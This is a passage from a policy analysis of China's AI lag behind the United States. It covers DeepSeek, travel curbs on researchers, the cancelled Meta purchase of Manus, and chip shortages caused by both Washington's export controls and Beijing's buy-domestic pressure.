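The problem with this view is that officials must know which field to protect. The Soviet leadership knew that an atomic bomb was possible once the Americans had used one. Chinese officials backed computer vision in the years before ChatGPT, but language models turned out to matter more. They don't seem to have picked DeepSeek either, though they did help pay for the universities that trained its staff. Stanford HAI considers state support for open models a substantial reason for their success, but not the only one.

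### Was the state not yet watching?

R1's success is also consistent with two different accounts of Chinese politics. Political control may not limit research at the frontier. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have succeeded because it was too small for officials to notice, in which case its success would bring controls that make another model like R1 less likely.

Carnegie's history partly supports the second account. It describes DeepSeek in 2024 as a small, unknown start-up and says that R1 seems to have surprised China's leaders. Officials then took much more interest. The authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. Premier Li Qiang had invited Liang to a meeting on the day of R1's release, so the company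 was not completely unknown in Beijing, but the model was finished by then.

If attention from the state does serious harm, DeepSeek should have slowed down after January 2025, and in some ways it did. DeepSeek's list of releases shows 16 months between V3 and the preview of V4, with only intermediate versions in between, and the company lost its place as China's leading developer. But a chip shortage could also have caused the slowdown, and Carnegie reported in 2025 that the shortage might be delaying R1's successor. DeepSeek may also have lost its lead because rivals could copy its published methods.

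Chinese AI companies probably don't need to escape Beijing's notice to succeed, though close supervision may have hurt DeepSeek itself. Alibaba had been under close scrutiny since 2020 and still built the Qwen models, which developers use around the world. Chinese models as a whole also kept improving after 2025, when Beijing was clearly paying attention to AI.

The rules for public chatbots were already in force before officials took an interest in DeepSeek as a company, and DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid forbidden subjects. R1 is therefore good evidence that censorship doesn't stop a laboratory from coming close to the frontier. Most controls on staff and investors came later, so R1 is poor evidence about their effects.

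### Following and leading

R1 matched what OpenAI had already done, and knowing that a goal can be reached helps even a laboratory that copies nothing. DeepSeek released an early version of R1 in November 2024, two months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But DeepSeek can't have learned everything from OpenAI, since it had published its GRPO training method early that year. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of DeepSeek's method was new, because American companies keep most of their methods secret.

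Chinese researchers have produced original methods that others use. In 2025 the French company Mistral adopted a modified form of GRPO for its reasoning model, Magistral. A more fundamental example dates from 2015, when researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory invented residual networks, whose connections let information skip past layers and so made very deep networks practical to train. Nearly every large language model now relies on such connections. Microsoft is American, but the researchers did this work under Communist Party rule. DeepSeek has also borrowed from abroad, training V3 to predict several tokens ahead with a technique from researchers at Meta.

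A country can therefore lead in some methods while trailing in capabilities, and the lag measures only capabilities. DeepSeek's best inventions made it cheaper to reach a given level of capability. Because the company published them, American laboratories could use them too, so the inventions probably shortened China's lag by less than they would have if kept secret.

If political control mainly suppresses originality, it will do little damage while Chinese companies have someone to follow. It could limit them later, when they reach the frontier and have to decide for themselves what to try next. R1 can't show whether such a limit exists. A Chinese model that was the first in the world to reach a new level of general ability would be strong evidence against it. On Epoch's index, no Chinese model had done this by July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out, but a shortage of chips and money would explain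 that as well as political control would.

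## Travel curbs on AI researchers and the cancelled sale of Manus

For years, Beijing has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Since 2025 it has reportedly extended such limits to private AI companies. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that Meta had bought four months earlier. These controls affect whom researchers can meet and who can invest in their companies.

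### Who needs permission to travel

Only one of the travel controls below is published law. The others come from press reports that rely on unnamed people.

| Date | Control | People affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press report |
| March 2025 | Employer holds passports | Some DeepSeek staff | Press report |
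| May 2026 | Official approval before foreign trips | Selected founders, researchers and executives | Press report |
| September 15, 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
| September 28, 2026 | Official approval before relatives' trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Press report |

The reports about passports are the least clear. The US technology news site The Information reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key research staff. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes the measure to the Chinese government in its first sentence and to High-Flyer two paragraphs later. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed who ordered it or how many people it affected. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees, so holding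 a few dozen passports might have been enough to restrict most of its important researchers.

The approval requirement is stricter than the earlier advice because officials can refuse permission to travel. Bloomberg first described it on May 26, in a report carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials reportedly choose individuals for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, though they didn't necessarily need permission. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the companies affected, but it was unclear how many of their staff were on the list.

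In September Bloomberg reported that agencies had begun telling founders and executives about wider travel limits. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, some spouses and children now need approval even for short trips, but this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already notified several specialists, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. A likely purpose is to ensure researchers return, since few would take a job abroad if their children couldn't join them.

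Both of the 2026 reports come from Bloomberg, so their repetition by many other outlets isn't independent confirmation. The reports are detailed and consistent enough to make some kind of approval system likely. The number of people it covers is unknown, and a system covering 50 people would affect Chinese research very differently from one covering 5,000.

### What the published exit rules allow

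Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, State Council Order No. 841, and the government announced it on July 31, 2026. Its aims include protecting travellers' rights and national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 is the part that matters for AI, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives its text in Chinese and English.

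Under Article 4, officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving China for six months to three years if they have endangered national security through illegal activity abroad. The same limits apply to people detained for travel-document fraud or illegal border crossings. The commerce ministry and other central departments can also ban a person from leaving for breaking rules on export controls or technology transfer, if the breach may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets no maximum length for this last kind of ban.

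Article 4 of the regulation names no industry and applies only where there has been a violation. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that officials may not stop people from leaving the country solely because of their occupation or employer. They also find no new general system of exit approval in the regulation. Some commentary makes the regulation sound broader than it is. For example, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes it as specifically targeting people in batteries, rare earths and AI whose expertise threatens security.

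If they are right, the approval list that Bloomberg describes must have some other basis. It could be an older law, in force since 2013, that lets central government departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger "national security or interests". It could also be informal pressure, since few Chinese companies would refuse a request from the ministry that regulates them.

Requiring a violation also protects researchers less than it seems to, because they can export technology without carrying anything across a border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer. They single out core teams that relocate and employees who join foreign competitors. A researcher preparing a talk for a foreign conference might reasonably be unsure which details are safe to mention.

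Officials must give a banned person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI case could easily fall under that exception. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects outsiders to learn how China uses its wide powers only when actual cases arise. The CAC has tried to reassure the public that the rules target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

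### The sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025, an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does other tasks for its users. Chinese state media and Wuhan's government praised it as "the next DeepSeek", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). A month after the launch, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark invested $75 million. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and Fortune (2026) cites a report that the US Treasury was investigating Benchmark's deal.

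The founders then reduced the company's ties to China. They put it under a Cayman Islands holding company and moved its headquarters to Singapore in June 2025. UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that they transferred 40 core engineers and laid off the rest of their 120 employees. By December, Manus was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Meta bought it for about $2 billion and said that no Chinese owners would remain.

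Beijing still regarded the business as Chinese. The commerce ministry announced an assessment of the purchase on January 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and required everyone involved to withdraw. Its one-line statement didn't name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*.

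The order gave no reasons. O'Melveny, an American law firm, points out that the commission prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" without identifying a particular company, which suggests it was targeting the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration. Beijing used security-review measures in force since 2021. According to Zhou (2026) in *The Meta-Manus deal*, this is probably the first publicly reported case in which those measures stopped a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI.

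Beijing does not treat every company that moves abroad this way. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, contrasts Manus with ByteDance, which moved TikTok's American business into a majority American-owned joint venture in early 2026. It also mentions the shopping platforms Shein and Temu, which have head offices abroad but still rely on Chinese merchants and supply chains. An AI start-up can take most of its value abroad because its main assets are its code and a few dozen engineers.

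The founders' exit bans also show that Beijing didn't need Order No. 841 to stop people from leaving China. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation, argues that the new regulation mainly gives such bans a clear legal basis.

Meta and Manus took months to separate. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus warned some users that it would delete everything they had created since the acquisition (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By October Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, and was planning to hire in China and abroad. It had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice Meta's price (China Money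 Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*, 2026).

The cancelled sale deprived Manus's investors of the cash Meta would have paid for their shares. A high valuation in a new funding round doesn't replace that cash, because it is only the price at which somebody bought a small part of the company. Manus also spent much of 2026 with its future uncertain while a rival agent, OpenClaw, won over many developers. Most start-ups in the same position would not have $100 million in revenue to attract replacement investors.

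Manus is a minor case in the race between the best models, though. It is known for an agent, not for training frontier models, so its sale would have given Meta a good product and some good engineers, and its return gives China much the same. The order probably matters more as a warning to other founders that moving to Singapore won't necessarily free them to sell.

### Permission to take American money

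Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, another Chinese model developer, would need government approval to accept American capital. *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions* summarises the report. As with most of the travel curbs, the evidence is a press report rather than a published rule.

Beijing's requirement probably blocks little investment at present, because Washington already bars most of the investment it covers. American investors had been pulling out of Chinese start-ups before either government's latest rules. If Moonshot fails to raise money in California, nobody could work out how much each government's rules contributed. Beijing's rule would matter much more if Washington lifted its own.

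The Manus order could also discourage foreign investors. Like the crackdown that began in 2020, it makes start-ups harder to sell, since few buyers can pay $2 billion for a three-year-old company and several of those buyers are American. If Beijing may cancel such a sale after the buyer has paid, a cautious investor will pay less for shares in similar start-ups. Chinese investors can provide some of the missing money, as they did for Manus, but the largest Chinese companies compete with the start-ups they fund.

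### What China gains and loses by keeping people in

The argument for travel controls is that they keep knowledge and skills in China. A leading researcher knows which experiments failed, which settings worked and what the laboratory plans to do next, and a foreign rival can learn all of this by hiring that one person. Chinese companies would also struggle to replace the researcher.

The harms are less direct. American companies keep most of their methods secret, but people pick up some of them in conversation. A researcher who can't attend a conference misses those conversations and the chance to recruit Chinese students finishing degrees abroad. Those students may hesitate to come home if they expect to need permission for every later trip. An ambitious engineer in Beijing also has a reason to leave before becoming important enough for the list. Bloomberg noted this last risk in both of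 its 2026 reports.

Whether the controls increase the number of leading researchers in China depends on three quantities:

net gain = departures prevented − returns lost − early departures caused.

Suppose the controls stop 30 leading researchers a year from moving abroad, but also deter 20 others from returning and prompt 15 promising graduates to leave who would otherwise have stayed. China then has five fewer people each year than it would have had without the controls. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic that some of the harm would come later than the benefit. Keeping the 30 helps at once because they are already prominent, while the 15 graduates would have needed several years to become leading researchers. A policy that does harm in the long run could therefore look successful at first.

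Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than limits on capital. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she told the broadcaster DW, as Prior reports. Her example fits manufacturing better than AI, because an engineer has to travel to set up a factory in Hungary, while an AI researcher can train models in Hangzhou without leaving China. For AI laboratories, the damage would come mostly from lost contact with researchers abroad and from people who choose to work elsewhere.

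Foreigners may also visit China less. In September 2026 the US State Department warned Americans about exit bans imposed without a fair and transparent process. The new regulation could also complicate emigrants' return. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese-born researcher who has become an American citizen generally needs a visa or visa-free entry, and a work permit. Song and Guan expect officials to find inconsistencies in people's identity papers more easily.

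### Where Chinese researchers work

The best-known figures on AI researchers' movement predate the 2026 controls. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, studied roughly the top fifth of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of this group working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47% over the same period.

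If nearly all the researchers working in China had also studied there, the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed or came back rose from about 38% to 60%. So China was keeping a much larger share of its researchers several years before officials reportedly began requiring approval for trips. Better jobs at home, the pandemic and American hostility could all have contributed.

Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. So China's gains probably came mainly from younger people who never left, or who returned soon after their studies. DeepSeek's V2 team fits this pattern, since Liang Wenfeng said it included nobody who had returned from abroad. If the pattern holds generally, Beijing loses few established researchers by discouraging return, but it could lose a lot by making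 young researchers nervous.

American policy has pushed some of the same people towards China. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, among other cases. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to Chinese institutions that support the military, and in 2025 his administration said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. Unlike Beijing's curbs, which keep people in China, these measures mostly keep them out of the United States. Students who are turned away may go to Canada or Britain, but many will stay in China. Chinese laboratories could therefore gain researchers from American restrictions even if Beijing's own controls drive others away.

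Evidence from conference attendance has the same problem. Fewer Chinese researchers at American conferences would be an early sign of lost contact, but difficulty getting American visas could be the cause. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because some participants had trouble getting visas. Conferences in countries that admit Chinese visitors easily would be a better test. If Chinese authors kept publishing at those conferences but stopped attending, Beijing's controls would be the more likely explanation, especially if the missing authors worked for companies that Bloomberg has named.

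### When the effects would show

Changes in investment and travel should appear within months. Manus had new investors less than six months after the order, and a researcher notices a refused trip immediately. By the end of 2026, founders who want foreign buyers may already be starting their companies outside China, so that the Chinese government has no Chinese business to reclaim. These companies would be hard to count because they would not appear in Chinese statistics.

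The effect on models will take longer to appear. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Bloomberg first described the approval requirement, and its researchers had probably learned most of what they needed well before then. The model's short lag behind the frontier is therefore weak evidence that the travel curbs are harmless. The curbs would cause a fixed delay if they only made Chinese laboratories learn each foreign method a month later, but the gap would grow if they also drove away some of the best graduates every year.

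A student who started university in China in 2026 will typically graduate in 2030 and then decide whether to study or work abroad. Researchers finishing doctorates now will decide sooner, so a fall in the number returning to China could show up in employment data by about 2028. American visa policy may have changed again by then, which could also affect how many return, so the best comparison would be with Chinese graduates in fields where Beijing doesn't restrict travel.

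## Chip shortages caused by Washington and by Beijing

Chinese AI developers mostly blame their lag on a shortage of chips, not on censorship or travel limits. Washington has contributed to the shortage by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing has contributed since 2025 by pressing Chinese companies to avoid the American chips they can still get. Only Beijing's pressure is a Chinese political restriction, so it matters how much of the shortage each government causes.

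### What laboratories need chips for

Training takes more arithmetic as a model and its training text grow. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model applies to each token and D the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, compares the largest publicly known training runs of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as many. The two models were much closer in ability than that, because each further gain in ability takes far more compute than the last.

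Laboratories also need chips for their many small experiments. A laboratory with few chips tries fewer ideas and finds its mistakes later.

Serving users takes chips away from both of these. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which already used most of theirs to meet daily demand. If a company keeps serving all its customers during a shortage, its research loses a larger share of compute than the company as a whole. For example, a company with 100 units of compute that needs 70 for customers has 30 left for research. Losing 20 units would cut its research compute to 10, a loss of two thirds. Open weights relieve some of this pressure because foreign data centres full of American chips can also serve Chinese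 models, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

### How large the shortfall is

The best-known estimate is attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports from the minutes that DeepSeek has about 5% of the computing power of leading American companies and thinks it is 12 to 18 months behind them. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a range of six to 18 months for the whole Chinese industry, while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* gives about two years. These are three accounts of the same remarks, so they don't confirm one another. Most of their combined range is longer than the three to eight months that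 broad benchmark tests suggest.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and Bloomberg could not verify them. But in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Bloomberg reporters Fan and Li (2026) found that DeepSeek had suspended a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. His frustration suggests that the minutes may be genuine, since he would have had less reason to be upset if they were invented.

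Even if the minutes are accurate, Liang had reasons to stress chips. He was raising money to buy them, and his investors included a state AI fund. Few founders would blame the government in front of such an investor. According to a translated transcript published by The Low Down (2026), he also named other causes. He thought China's resources were spread across too many companies building the same kind of model. He also said Chinese laboratories had spent only half a year on high-quality data annotation, in which skilled people write and grade examples for a model to learn from. He expected this work to take about another year and said more money would not speed it up much.

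The spending gap is also large. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America had put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion, which would cut the American advantage from about ninefold to less than fourfold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion in 2026. Some of the spending gap is a result of the chip controls, because a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has less to spend money on.

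Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China in total. China would be much further behind if it relied on its own factories. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours chip controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Most of the compute behind China's best models is therefore still American in origin.

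### Washington's controls

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Washington restricted the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has plenty of memory, so it is better suited to running models for users than to training them.

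US policy changed direction repeatedly in 2025. Washington stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again in the summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind its best. IFP, a Washington think tank, had estimated that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were only 1.5 times as good for training, so a Chinese laboratory could match an American training system by paying about 50% more. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the H200 decision would help Chinese companies make up for scarce compute in the short term.

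Chinese laboratories could also get American compute by renting it in data centres abroad. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives accounts from several experts who attended a Shanghai AI conference in July. People in the industry told them that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware reached through offshore partners. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.

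Washington moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. The rule's effect will depend on how often officials refuse licences.

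Moonshot seems to have the most to lose, since it allegedly used the kind of overseas access that the rule restricts. With fewer chips, it would probably take longer to develop each new model. If the time between its major releases went from six months to 12, its average lag would rise by about three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows between releases.

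Z.ai may be in a better position. Washington put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so it has had longer to prepare. It has also trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Paul Triolo, one of the experts at the Shanghai conference, expected Z.ai to rent Huawei or state-owned capacity and adapt selected models to run on both kinds of chip. He thought Moonshot would keep its main training on Nvidia hardware unless the supply or the legal risk became unacceptable. He wrote this before the November rule, which may have created that risk.

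Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models across the industry could fall up to nine months behind. The rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot was already selling in October, so the rule's first effects on Chinese models should appear in 2027.

### Blocks on distillation

Distillation saves a company some of the compute and labour that a stronger model's developer has already paid for. The stronger model's answers can replace examples that people would otherwise have to write. This matters in China. Liang reportedly told investors that annotation costs as much there as in the United States and that half of his core researchers were labelling data.

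In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic is the only source for these numbers, and it wants tighter controls on its Chinese rivals. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by September US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but it also cites analysts who said this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

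Distillation could save a good deal of time in the later stages of training, but very little in pretraining. On a rough assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. No company could build a frontier model from so little. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in one of the main stages of R1's later training, and Moonshot's exchanges would provide more than four times as many.

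To keep Chinese labs from copying their models, American companies close suspicious accounts and hide the models' full reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. If they succeed, China's lag will grow for a reason unrelated to Beijing's rules, even if its supply of chips doesn't change.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

Beijing's campaign against Nvidia is harder to follow because officials have published few of their instructions. Most of what outsiders know comes from news reports based on unnamed sources. Still, it is fairly clear that several times, when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell a chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

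| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | |
| July and August 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Questions Nvidia about security risks in the H20, then reportedly urges companies to avoid it |
| September 2025 | | Reportedly tells large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China |
| November 2025 | | Reportedly bars foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money |
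| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow the H200 | |
| January 2026 | Publishes the terms for H200 sales | Reportedly limits H200 purchases to special cases, then approves some for large companies |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips abroad | |

The CAC, which also reviews chatbots, questioned Nvidia in July 2025, and the Financial Times reported that the agency also issued the September order. H20 shipments had not resumed by December 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). Washington had been willing to license the chip for months, so Beijing was probably the main obstacle by then.

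Beijing has left room for exceptions. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models) while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. The paper calls this a dual-track approach, which uses Chinese chips where they work best and saves American ones for training. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The general policy was still in place in December 2026, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant.

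Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have also offered cloud companies discounts of up to 50% on electricity. Luong notes that the data centres with subsidised power often run on Chinese chips. The discounts partly offset the cost of the extra power that these less efficient chips need.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

The clearest case of harm from this policy is the delay of DeepSeek's planned successor to R1. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train on them, and it couldn't complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The newspaper's sources said the training problems were the main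 reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May.

Training on an unfamiliar chip is much harder than running inference on one. To answer a user, a company needs a small group of chips for a few seconds, and if one fails, another group can take over. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging results for weeks, so a single faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Nvidia's customers have spent many years finding and fixing such problems in its software.

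The report doesn't show how much time DeepSeek lost. Its sources also blamed slow data labelling, which agrees with Liang's reported comments about annotation. DeepSeek did not release a preview of V4 until April 2026, but not all of that wait can be attributed to Huawei. The authorities apparently encouraged rather than ordered DeepSeek to use Ascend. Under such close official attention, DeepSeek may not have felt free to refuse, but it felt free to return to Nvidia a few months later. This suggests a delay of some months at one laboratory, not a lasting limit on what it could build.

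Huawei's chips have improved since. At the Shanghai conference, the company showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips so that they work almost like one computer. Using many chips makes up for their weakness, but it is expensive and helps more with training than with the cost of each answer. Users told Graylin that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind the best foreign ones and that adapting models to them took a lot of engineers' time.

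Liang's leaked remarks are more favourable to Huawei. According to Zhang, Liang considered Huawei's large systems comparable with Nvidia's in performance and price, and thought the main problem was that Huawei couldn't make enough of them. Digital Citizen's summary of the same remarks puts Huawei's price 50 to 200% higher than Nvidia's, so at least one account is wrong or incomplete. According to the same summary, training one of the very largest models would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, which is 8% of the 200,000 needed.

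ChinaTalk also quotes Liang saying that bigger companies need Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably meant Nvidia chips obtained outside the American rules. He described DeepSeek's Huawei purchases mainly as support for a domestic industry. If that is right, DeepSeek spent money and engineering time on Huawei chips for political reasons but could still train on Nvidia hardware.

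### How much of the lag compute could explain

A simple model gives an idea of how long China's lag would be if compute were the only difference between the two countries. Suppose the compute behind frontier models grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful, which is roughly in line with Epoch AI's historical estimates. The frontier's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. If Chinese laboratories learn the methods immediately but have only 1/k as much compute, they reach each level of ability later by

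lag in years = ln k ÷ ln 12.

| Compute advantage of the United States | Where the figure comes from | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Scenario by the AI Futures Project | 7.8 months |
| 7 times | Wang's national comparison | 9.4 months |
| 20 times | Liang's leaked minutes | 14.5 months |
| 33 times | Largest known training runs of 2025 | 16.9 months |

*Why America Wins* presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario's fivefold ratio gives a lag at the top of the measured range of three to eight months, and its other ratios give longer lags than most benchmark tests have found. Scarce compute could therefore explain all of China's lag, even if Beijing had imposed no political restrictions. The 20-fold ratio gives a lag within the range that Zhang attributes to Liang, though this may be a coincidence.

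This doesn't prove that political restrictions are harmless, because other factors could be hiding a delay that Beijing's restrictions cause. The model predicts a longer lag than the actual one, so something must be helping Chinese laboratories catch up. Likely candidates are distillation, efficient designs and the advantages of following the leaders, but nobody has measured their combined effect well.

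The estimated lag also depends on whether better methods keep reaching China. If they stopped after some date, a sevenfold compute disadvantage would soon mean a far longer lag. How much compute one project can use matters more than the national total. The AI Futures Project expected China to trail by only three to six months, despite having a fifth as much compute, because the government would concentrate its chips in a single national effort. Liang's complaint that China has too many laboratories suggests that this hasn't happened. Politics may therefore affect the lag through Beijing's choice not to concentrate chips, as well as through its restrictions.

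Compute is also a poor explanation for how the lag has changed. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and much less time to match most later models, even though Washington repeatedly tightened its chip controls over that period. Smuggling and rented chips may have weakened the controls, while Chinese laboratories learned to do more with the chips they had.

The same formula can put a rough size on Beijing's contribution. If its purchasing policy deprived Chinese laboratories of a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have had, the lag would grow by

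ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.09 years,

or about one month. Losing half would add 3.3 months. The true share is unknown, but it was probably small for the leading laboratories while they could rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy them unofficially. A company that couldn't import an H200 could use a better chip in Malaysia. The November rule makes that harder, so every American chip that Beijing turns away may now cost Chinese laboratories more than it did in 2025.

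### Losing time now to secure supply later

Beijing's policy could still benefit China. Washington stopped sales of the H20 and allowed them again within a few months, and it let Chinese companies rent chips abroad for years before it required licences. A country whose AI industry depends on American chips can lose its supply at any time. When Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead, they give it revenue and their engineers report faults, which should make its next chips easier to use. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release four new Ascend chips over three years.

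Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated how much Chinese chip production might matter by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

| Policy in Washington | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, with Chinese companies renting from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
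| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By the formula above, fast rather than slow growth in Chinese output would shorten the 2030 lag by about six months under strict controls and about two and a half months under the transactional policy. If Beijing's policy adds one month of lag in the meantime, it would need to raise the chance of fast growth by about 17 percentage points to offset that month under strict controls, or by about 40 points under the transactional policy. Beijing's approach therefore makes more sense the more Beijing expects Washington to cut China off.

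All of this assumes that refusing American chips helps Chinese factories produce more, which is doubtful. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, refusing Nvidia's reduces China's compute without increasing Huawei's sales. Liang reportedly said production capacity was the main constraint, and IFP argued that American exports would do little to slow China's progress towards self-reliance. Chinese contacts told Graylin that the country was about five years from having its own usable version of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which it can't import. More orders for finished chips won't bring those machines much sooner.

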